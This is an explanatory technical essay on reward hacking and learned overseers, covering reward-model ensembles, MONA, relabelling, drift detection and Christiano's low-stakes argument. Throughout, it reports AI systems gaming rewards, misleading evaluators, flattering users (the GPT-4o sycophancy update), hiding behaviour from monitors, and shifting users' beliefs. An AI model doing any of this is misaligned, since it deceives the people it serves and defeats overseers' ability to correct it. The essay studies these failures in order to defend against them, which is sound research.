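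Keeping an agent close to its starting version in one stage of training may lead it to exploit the reward more in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious training on stored data had this effect on reasoning models once they began training on their own new outputs. The finding concerns one kind of failure, in which the agent produces outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

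### Several reward models and pessimistic scores

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general principle, pessimism, as assigning a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain. Suppose five models score one output 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five score another 2.5. The first output has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, but the second ranks higher if the developer uses the lowest score (2.5 to 2) or the average minus half the variance (2.5 to 1).

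Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these three rules using five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting values. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 outputs, both pessimistic rules prevented over-optimization, but the plain average did not when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

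In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the agent improved much less.

The method fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. In the earlier example of the overseer who dislikes long answers, all five models would overrate an 800-word answer, so no pessimistic rule would correct its score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) reported that reward models built on separately pretrained language models did better than those that differed only in the final stage of training, but agents still found outputs that every model overrated.

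*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving, who found in 2022 that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, and attributed this partly to the models all starting from the same language model. Coste and colleagues' reward models also shared a starting model, as well as their data, so their good results show that pessimism removes errors due to chance in training, but not that it removes errors due to gaps in the labels.

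### Training on one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps. In a grid game called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the first box in the hole. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent learns to do it only because ordinary reinforcement learning credits early actions with later rewards.

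*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the credit an action gets for later rewards. Ordinary training adjusts each action to increase r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, the rewards for that step and all later ones. MONA uses only r₁ + A, where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer. Developers could use a learned model of the overseer to supply A.

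Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on thorough held-out tests. In a second task, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality in ways the monitor missed, but it did not learn to do this with MONA.

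The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one variant, a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task and approval was based on the outcome. Nationality again affected the decisions. The overseer must therefore judge whether a step seems sensible before seeing its results, so the agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and propose it for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

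A learned approval signal has not yet matched a perfect one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. It also never did so with the best learned overseer, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The runs were short pilots, so the agents may have needed more training. Because the agent rarely finished the task, the result is weak evidence that a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

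MONA does nothing about exploits that take a single step, such as flattering the user in one reply.

### Whether labelling can keep up with the agent

When developers discover an exploit, they can have the overseer label examples of it and retrain the reward model. Corrected labels fixed one loophole in Road Runner. Developers can also look for exploits in advance by training another model to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. In the long term, it is unclear whether developers can fix exploits faster than an increasingly capable agent finds them.

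Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that a model trained on human labels will mostly match them but will contain what he calls "squiggles". These are inputs that look ordinary, judged by the training data, but on which the model's answer departs from what people meant. For example, tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier misidentify it. A weak agent rarely comes across such inputs, but a powerful one searches through so many unusual possibilities that it will find some, including kinds that no labelled set covers. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove the squiggles.

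Christiano accepts that the methods may need a lot of repair at first, but he argues that developers can do this work in advance, on smaller systems whose failures are not catastrophic, and in parallel with building larger ones. He compares the problem to writing an encryption library. The first versions have faults, but once the algorithm works, users can respond to faster computers by using longer keys instead of inventing a new method each time. He put the chance that AI alignment is this kind of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that it isn't. He also wanted arrangements for continuous repair in case he was wrong.

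Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the effort needed to make a learned overseer robust grows faster than the agent's ability to find its mistakes. The measured curves give Christiano some support, since β fell smoothly as reward models grew and the larger agent did not over-optimize more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of agent, neither able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for agents that can. Yudkowsky's expectation fits better with the errors shared by separately trained reward models and the over-optimization that remained after four rounds of relabelling, although four rounds with small models can't show how much would remain after more.

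A similar contest occurs on a smaller scale when an agent tries again after an approval predictor refuses it. If the predictor wrongly approves 10% of attempts at a forbidden result, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 27% in three attempts and 88% in twenty. Similar attempts usually get similar verdicts, so the real increase may be smaller, but a limit on repeated refusals still helps. Using the predictor's verdicts as a training reward is riskier. Farquhar and colleagues note that a capable agent trained against a monitor can learn to hide unwanted behaviour from it instead of giving the behaviour up.

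### When the overseer is the one fooled

The gold models in these experiments are never wrong, because the researchers define the truth as whatever those models score highly. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup leaves out a second gap, between the answers people give and what they want. They mention a robot hand that people trained by choosing between video clips, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

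Relabelling exposes an agent that fools only the reward model, because the model predicts high scores for its output but the overseer's fresh answers are poor. If the agent fools the overseer, the fresh answers are good as well. Relabelling then adds more approvals of the misleading output to the data, and a more accurate reward model rewards it more reliably. Only answers from an informed overseer, or an independent check of the facts, can show that the output is misleading.

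*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, in question answering and programming, training on an imperfect reward taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. The researchers also tried rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The model was then correct more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer who tracked only approval would have judged this training a failure. In question answering, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

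Real human feedback can also contribute to such a problem, as a deployed model showed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

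According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. It has not published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

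The ratings were genuine answers from users, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have favoured agreeable replies. Users rated how a reply felt at the time, which is closer to their current answer than to their informed one. The final check before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy. The company released the model because the test results and user reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

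## When the overseer's standards change

The gold models that replace people in over-optimization experiments apply a fixed standard, but people don't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked volunteers which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed three to five sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time on average. They changed their answers least often when one patient was better on nearly every count.

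The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, error rates were 5–16% higher than for stable people, and they rose over time.

### Why the answer to the same case changes

Concept drift, a change in the answer to the same case, is simplest when someone rewrites a rule. If the company in the "old-exports" example drops its ticket requirement, every answer that relied on the missing ticket is immediately out of date. Social norms change more slowly and without an announced date.

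A staffing change can change a team's answers even if no reviewer changes their standards. Suppose one reviewer refuses 2% of a type of request and another refuses 10%. If the lenient reviewer handles 80% of these requests and the strict one handles the rest, the team refuses 3.6%. If they swap shares, the team refuses 8.4%. A model that records who gave each answer, as jury learning does, can distinguish this effect from a change in either reviewer's standards.

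Reviewers also answer differently when they are tired, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, but most would probably not defend those answers the next morning. Finally, people work out what they want by looking at examples, so reviewing itself changes their standards.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this last cause criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They gave nine practitioners who had built products on language models a tool for writing automatic checks, called EvalGen. The participants used it to check a model's work extracting up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, chose criteria, and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

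Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, though in EvalGen this meant finishing the current round and starting another. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, so those labels did not match the participant's judgment even when they were recorded.

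It is unclear whether criteria would settle if people graded for longer. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this with courts, which keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive. But the sessions were short and most participants had no time to iterate, so the study can't show what happens after a thousand grades. In the proper-noun example, participants may simply have lowered their standard to what the model could do.

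### Why more old answers make the model worse

Concept drift makes some old answers false, so a larger log of old answers can do more harm. Suppose a team approved 90% of requests to publish changes directly, and after a bad week approves only 10%. A model that ignores dates and learns from 1,000 old answers and 100 new ones will predict approval with a probability of (900 + 10)/1,100, or 83%. With 10,000 old answers, the prediction rises to 89%, further from the current rate of 10%, even though its standard error falls from 1.1 percentage points to 0.3.

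The usual checks don't detect the change. Several models trained on the same log will agree with one another, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. A test set drawn at random from that log consists mostly of answers from before the change, so the model will score well on it.

### Detecting a change from audits

Audits can reveal the change because they compare the model's decisions with the overseer's current judgments. Suppose a learned overseer makes 10,000 decisions a day, the human overseer audits 50 of them at random, and the two normally disagree on 3%. The developer wants to know soon if disagreement rises to 8%. The audit would then find about four disagreements a day instead of one or two, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance in a single day's results.

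A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence over many days. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and never falls below it. Each audit changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at the higher rate:

disagreement: + ln(0.08/0.03) = +0.981

agreement: + ln(0.92/0.97) = −0.053

At 3% disagreement, the score drifts down towards zero. At 8%, it rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.981 − 0.92 × 0.053 = 0.030 per audit, so it would take about 6.9/0.030 = 230 audits to reach an alarm threshold of 6.9. At 50 audits a day, that is nearly five days, during which the model makes some 46,000 decisions, with about 2,300 more disagreements than at the old rate. With 500 audits a day, the alarm would come within half a day.

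The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees that false alarms are at least 1,000 audits apart on average. In this example the true average is far higher, around 60,000 audits, or more than three years. Lowering the threshold to 4 would cut the time to detect a real change to about 130 audits and still give a false alarm only about every ten weeks.

The test is much worse at finding changes smaller than the one it was built for. If disagreement rises only to 5%, the score still falls slightly on average, and an alarm could take months. Many rule changes have effects this small. A new rule that affects one action in 200 can raise overall disagreement by at most half a percentage point, even if the model gets every affected case wrong. A developer who expects such changes needs to audit the affected kinds of action separately.

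Other standard detectors make different assumptions:

| Detector | When it raises an alarm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | One day's rate is far outside its usual range, typically by three standard deviations | The change is large and sudden |
| CUSUM | Accumulated evidence for a higher rate passes a threshold | The developer can name the normal rate and the rate worth catching |
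| Page–Hinkley test | Disagreement has exceeded its own running average by too much in total | The running average still mostly reflects the old standard |
| EWMA chart | An average that favours recent audits leaves its usual range | The developer knows the usual rate, and the change lasts long enough to move the average |
| DDM (drift detection method) | The error rate is well above the lowest level reached so far | Without drift, the error rate holds steady or falls |
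| ADWIN (adaptive windowing) | The older and newer parts of a window of recent audits have clearly different averages | Each standard lasts long enough to fill part of the window |

In their basic forms, they all treat the audits as independent of one another. A batch of 50 nearly identical actions from one project breaks that assumption and can set off a false alarm.

Disagreement between the model and the overseer can rise because the cases have changed (case shift) or because the overseer's standard has changed (concept drift). To tell the two apart, the developer can ask the overseer about some old cases again. If the answers are the same, the cases have changed. If they differ, the standard may have changed, or the overseer may be inconsistent. Repeating a few cases within one session, as Keswani and colleagues did, gives an estimate of how often the overseer's answers ordinarily vary,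 and the developer can compare the differences on old cases with that. Tests that monitor only the incoming actions don't help with concept drift, because the actions may not have changed.

### Relabelling and discounting old answers

The most reliable remedy is to have the overseer answer the affected cases again. Relabelling everything takes as much work as the original labelling, but relabelling after a known rule change can take far less, because only the answers the change affects need replacing. If nobody knows what changed, the developer has to relabel a sample before deciding which of the other answers to keep.

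A less demanding approach is to give old answers less weight. A sliding window discards answers older than a fixed age, while exponential discounting multiplies an answer's weight by a factor γ for each period that has passed. With γ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 periods. If the overseer's standard changed 20 periods ago and the log covers 100, the 20% of answers that reflect the new standard carry about 65% of the weight.

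*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) built this discount into Direct Preference Optimization. The method uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which an output's score can change over time, and it estimates current scores by giving older answers less weight. To create a known change, the researchers labelled 10,000 pairs with one reward model before a set date and another after it, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. When most labels had flipped and the change came late, ordinary training mainly learned the old preferences. The discounted method predicted the current ones up to 20 percentage points more accurately. It also did better when opinions moved gradually from typical US answers on global issues to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, with over 60% accuracy against about 55%.

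Discounting did as well as the other method when preferences were stable. Adding the date of each answer to the prompt, so that the model could infer the trend, barely helped. In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window eventually matched discounting but needed more training steps.

These gains come from simulated drift, where the dates are clean and reward models supply the labels. Real overseers change some standards and keep others, but a single discount rate gives less weight to old answers about both. The best rate also depends on how much preferences have changed, which the developer usually doesn't know. Son and colleagues' theoretical bound on the loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of answers, so halving it takes 16 times as many answers, compared with 4 times as many for the standard square-root bounds for stable preferences.

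Some newer methods are designed to forget more selectively. *PEARL* (2026) deals with cases where only some users' preferences have changed. In a simulation in which 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then didn't change them again, it finished 3.6 points ahead of a method that didn't explore. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes that a model infer the new preferences from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Its analysis found that choices alone aren't enough to identify those preferences, and that also recording how long people take to choose can solve this.

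### Giving the model the current policy as text

A classifier trained on labels learns the policy only from examples, so changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining. This typically takes weeks when the system also has to interpret images and video, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026). A language model can instead take the policy as part of its input, so an edit to the text applies from the next decision.

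In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a policy and a piece of content, reason about them, and return a verdict (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching expert judgments on policy-labelling tasks. When it launches a product, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and adjusts its wording as it learns more about the risks.

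In OpenAI's hardest test, a model was given several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%, and the ordinary model that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model is based on reached 32.5%. On two simpler moderation tests, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored between 79% and 83% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms.

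OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons about every item. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total compute. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. A trained classifier may still be the better choice for a stable policy with plenty of labels.

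Several later systems are faster or more accurate, although each used its own test:

| System | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks coding agents' prompts for confidential data | 96.8% with a full written policy, 64.6% with a one-line instruction | 669 milliseconds at the median |
| *Jev-Guard* (2026), which reviews agents' actions against an editable tree of rules | 93.7%, against 93.4% for a fine-tuned model that writes out its verdict | About 240 milliseconds per review |

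PolicyGuard's comparison suggests that a policy has to be written out in full. Putting the same rules in a structured data format gave 90.7%, while replacing the policy with irrelevant text gave 61.4%, so most of the improvement came from the content of the rules. *LPG* (2026) found that general models were accurate with the policy in the prompt, but three to four times slower than models that don't reason first.

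A model that is highly accurate under one policy may not follow the next one, because it may be relying on general ideas of harm that happen to match the first policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this by keeping the image the same and changing the policy so that the correct decision flips.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on policies of increasing difficulty. The benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies, and a model must name every rule that a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named the exact set 54.0% of the time when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the rules used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

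Exact matching gives lower scores than measuring accuracy on single decisions would. The policies average about 21 rules. If mistakes on different rules were independent, 54.0% would correspond to about 97% accuracy per rule and 12.9% to about 91%. The decline is still informative, because a new policy often consists of exceptions to an old one, and sometimes of terms that only one company uses.

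### Why unwritten practice is slower to pass on

A one-sentence policy change can change the correct answer in thousands of cases. If the company stops requiring a ticket for deletions from the shared drive, a model that reads the policy can apply the change at once, while a model that learns from audits has to wait for examples. If one action in 1,000 is such a deletion, 50 random audits a day will include one about every 20 days, and a single approval could be the auditor's mistake rather than a sign that the policy has changed.

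Before a model can follow an unwritten practice as text, somebody has to notice the practice and describe it, and people often can't describe it accurately until they see a case that their description gets wrong. In Shankar and colleagues' study, every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One participant meant that "#Nike" should not count as an entity, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second.

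Past decisions can fill some of the gap. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps its models and prompt fixed and follows policy changes by updating a library of decided cases. An organization could combine a written rule with a few decided cases that cover what it can't put into the rule. The cases need dates and reasons, or they will go out of date like any other old label.

### Which changes to follow

A model that ignores every change in the overseer's answers will go on enforcing rules the overseer has dropped, but one that follows every change will also pick up the effects of fatigue, haste and any influence the agent has on the overseer. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those caused by wandering attention. They found signs of both simplification and random variation in their participants, but it is hard to tell from choices alone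 why a person changed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that an answer given on the spot may differ from what the same person thinks once the consequences are known.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can change the person. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them gains by converting him, because the total score becomes positive at the third exposure. A system that keeps using Bob's original standard doesn't show him the theories. But if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his standard, the same rule would keep him one and steer him back if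 he began to doubt.

Regular retraining may not prevent this lock-in. Once the system has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for the same behavior whenever the developer collects new answers from him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the standard for judging the system's actions, and find a weakness in each:

| Standard used to judge each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's standard at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
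| The person's standard at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more freely |
| The person's standard at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| The standards the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| The current standard, but the person must develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the system little to do |
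| The current standard, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One standard chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All the standards the person might come to hold, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

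A reward model the developer constantly updates on the latest answers is closest to the first row, and one the developer never updates is closest to the third.

These are toy examples, so they prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues accept this objection and say they needed only existence proofs. They also assume that the system knows how the person's standards would change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because the problem remains even with full knowledge.

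Their definition of influence is more open to dispute. It compares the person with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for an assistant that someone uses all day. The framework also provides no way to distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits a story in which the change seems welcome, as it might with a teacher or therapist, and they conclude that somebody has to make a value judgment. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

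An approval predictor with a fixed agent creates no such incentive, because nothing trains the agent to win future approvals. But overseers can still adapt to an agent that isn't trying to influence them, as the participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns may have done. If the developer retrains the predictor on the relaxed answers, the agent's habits will have helped set the standard for judging it.

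A developer using a learned overseer should probably treat a deliberate change to the standard differently from a drift in reviewers' answers. An authorized, dated edit to the policy should take effect at once. If audits show the answers changing without such an edit, the developer should first give some of the changed cases, old and new, to rested reviewers who have time to explain their answers. If they stand by the new answers, the developer can write the change into the policy or relabel the affected cases. If they don't, the old answers were the better guide and reviewers need shorter sessions.

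In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this means choosing one standard as correct, so it has the weakness they identify. Whoever controls the policy decides which changes count, and a rule that nobody revisits stays in force even after most reviewers have stopped believing in it. It would help to give each rule a review date and to audit decisions based on old rules as well as the model's mistakes.

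## The argument for relying on predictions when stakes are low

No method described so far removes all of a learned overseer's errors, but a developer may still have good reason to rely on such a model if each error does little harm and is corrected soon enough. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) formalizes this idea.

### What counts as low stakes

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if an AI system could quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, because retraining would then come too late.

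In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the value of the outcome if the system makes every later decision well. The latency, k, is the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of a given one. The system can do at most ρk damage before retraining. Stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost.

Christiano wants the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to grow no faster than ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, this bound would be ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only once T exceeds k², because below that it is larger than the loss from getting every decision as wrong as possible.

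The stakes of a poor meeting summary are usually low, because the reader loses a few minutes or asks for another. They are high if a doctor relies on the same summary to choose a treatment, so the type of output alone doesn't determine the stakes.

Deleting a scratch file is low-stakes if a backup exists and someone can restore the file for, say, $5 worth of time, but not if the file held the only copy of a month's measurements.

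The argument is hardest to apply when a single cause produces a thousand small errors. Suppose an approval predictor allows the deletion of any folder whose name begins with "tmp", and one department keeps finished work in such folders. At $5 each, a thousand deletions cost $5,000. If they can all happen before the next retraining, the developer has to consider whether a $5,000 loss would be acceptable, rather than a $5 one. And if the folders include every copy of one dataset, deleting the first copies does almost no harm, but deleting the last destroys the data. Because ρ is the largest difference any decision can make, this situation isn't low-stakes, even though nearly all the deletions were harmless.

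Stakes depend on the action, backups and the speed of retraining, so a developer can lower them with better backups or faster retraining.

### Counterfactual oversight as a way to train

Developers usually label their data before they release a model, so the data may go out of date or contain coincidences that don't hold in use. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes an alternative that turns the thought experiment of the human in the counterfactual loop into a training scheme. Each decision still has a small probability ε of being randomly selected for human review, but the draw now happens after the model has decided. The human's answer becomes training data and, in the version used here, also replaces the model's decision. Developers keep retraining the model while it is in use.

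The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* page lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the idea. According to the project summary, human control of each decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI systems become more capable.

Because the draw ignores the content of the case, the training cases are a random sample of the cases that arise in use. By Bayes' rule, the probability of case x among the audited decisions is

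p(x | audit) = P(audit | x)·p(x) / P(audit) = ε·p(x) / ε = p(x)

If 1% of all decisions concern a shared drive, about 1% of audits will too. If the agent starts a new kind of work tomorrow, tomorrow's audits will include it in proportion. A model that can't predict which decisions will be drawn for audit can do well on those and badly on the others only by luck.

The equation fails if developers audit some kinds of cases at a higher rate than others, unless they weight the answers to compensate. If they audit all kinds at the same rate, rare cases are as rare among the audits as they are overall.

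Christiano thinks the scheme is close to what careful developers already do. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases, but he finds it interesting that a procedure requiring fairly few resources would still work in extreme cases.

### Why the average loss should fall

The argument for relying on predictions has five premises:

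- Each error costs at most a small amount δ, and people can repair the damage.
- The model can't foresee which decisions the human will audit.
- The model needs at most M corrections before it stops making mistakes.
- The human's answers are good enough to serve as corrections.
- The human's standards stay the same in the meantime.

One mistake, in this sense, can mean many bad decisions. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* gives the example of a learner that receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. It makes, on average, 99 bad decisions that nobody corrects and then one that somebody does. Ten mistakes correspond to about 1,000 bad decisions. In general, M mistakes correspond to M/ε bad decisions, so the expected loss is at most δM/ε and the expected loss per decision is at most

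δM / (εT)

M, δ and ε stay fixed as T grows, so the average loss per decision tends to zero. With M = 200, δ = $5 and ε = 1%, the total loss is at most $100,000. That averages at most 10 cents per decision over a million decisions, and 0.1 cents over a hundred million.

This calculation doesn't limit when the errors occur, so they could all fall in the first week or on the busiest day of the year. When stakes are low, the timing doesn't matter because only the total counts.

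### Objections to the premises

Somebody has to predict whether the stakes are low. A model that mistakes the only copy of a team's measurements for a scratch file misjudges the stakes as well as the action, so the developer can't let the same model decide which decisions are safe to leave to it. Limits in the agent's surroundings, such as backups, spending caps and restricted permissions, are more dependable because they reduce the harm from any action, including one the model misreads. But they have to cover everything the agent can do, so the argument applies only where somebody has built such limits. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable.

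Even when the random draw is unpredictable, audits can go wrong because the model may influence the answers. A reviewer who sees that the model approved an action may approve it too. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* therefore requires that people label a case without any influence from the model's output. A commenter there raises a harder problem. If several organizations use such systems with separate random draws, each system's unaudited outputs can still affect the people who label cases for the others. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that the computer that grades the model is part of the world and a capable enough system might tamper with it. Hiding the model's answer from reviewers keeps it from swaying their judgment. Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes tampering, so the developer has to make sure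 it can't happen.

The third premise, a limit on the number of corrections, has the most mathematical support. Suppose one of a million candidate rules always gives the overseer's answer, and the model follows the majority of the rules that no audit has contradicted. Every time an audit finds the model wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the model drops them. After at most 19 such corrections, only correct rules can be left, so M grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

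Real learners seldom meet these conditions. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that is told the true answer only when it predicts "yes", as someone learns whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. An approval predictor is in a similar position if a person reviews the actions it blocks but not the ones it approves. When some rule is always right, the expected number of mistakes over T decisions stays constant, grows with √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class of rules. For example, if the overseer would refuse one particular action out of an infinite list, a learner given every answer would find it after a single mistake, but with apple-tasting feedback the expected number of mistakes grows with √T. The average loss per decision still tends to zero under √T growth, but not when mistakes grow in proportion to T.

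There may also be no rule that is always right. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, drop that assumption. Their example is a platform that moderates posts and can afford only k human reviews in T decisions. The reviewer's answer takes effect and is the only feedback the learner gets. They prove that the best achievable regret, measured against the single action that would have done best overall, is of the order of

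min{T/√k, T²/k²}

For a million decisions and about 31,600 reviews, the regret is roughly 1,000, or 0.1% of decisions, ignoring constants and a factor for the number of possible actions. Each action can represent a candidate rule. Regret is measured against the best of these rules, so it can be low despite many errors if even that rule often disagrees with the overseer.

No comparable proof exists for neural networks. Christiano acknowledges that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, has a √T guarantee only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a poor solution. He argues that failing to find the best network should limit well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so it is fairer to compare against the best model that training can find. In 2021 he thought the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with this. The effect of a correction may also wear off,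 as it did in the Pong experiments.

Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* explains that a predictor can meet a proven guarantee and still have a bad pattern of errors. If it only has to do as well as a human in total, it could get every important decision wrong and make up for it by predicting trivial details better than any human. Christiano suggests requiring it to do as well as a human who can consult and overrule it, though he finds this unsatisfying. The problem largely disappears when stakes are low, because no handful of decisions matters much.

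A developer who can't estimate M can instead use the controller described in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which makes the agent more cautious after each observed failure and less cautious after safe actions. The long-run rate of loss converges to a target the developer chooses, whatever cases arise, provided that enough caution eliminates harmful actions. However, the failures have to be visible, and the guarantee covers only the long run.

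Low stakes do the least to support the fourth premise, that the human's answers are good enough. The model also learns the overseer's systematic errors from audits, and the resulting loss continues for as long as the system runs. Christiano recognizes this danger. He argues that even if safeguards made every large change slow, AI could still cause great trouble by making things worse in a thousand small steps that people can't understand.

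The best available reply is that rare audits can be thorough, but even a thorough audit would miss the convincing fake diamond. The average loss therefore tends towards the loss caused by the overseer's remaining systematic errors, which may be well above zero.

The argument assumes stable standards because a rule change makes some earlier corrections wrong and adds new ones to M. Standards need to last only long enough for a correction to prevent more harm than obtaining it caused. If they change at a steady pace, however, M grows in proportion to T, and the average loss levels off instead of approaching zero.

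### How often to audit

The same premises allow a rough calculation of the best audit rate. The following derivation is only an illustration. Each mistake goes through 1/ε bad decisions on average, counting the one the human audits. The human's answer replaces that last decision, so 1/ε − 1 of them do harm. If an audit costs c, the expected total cost is

δM(1/ε − 1) + cTε

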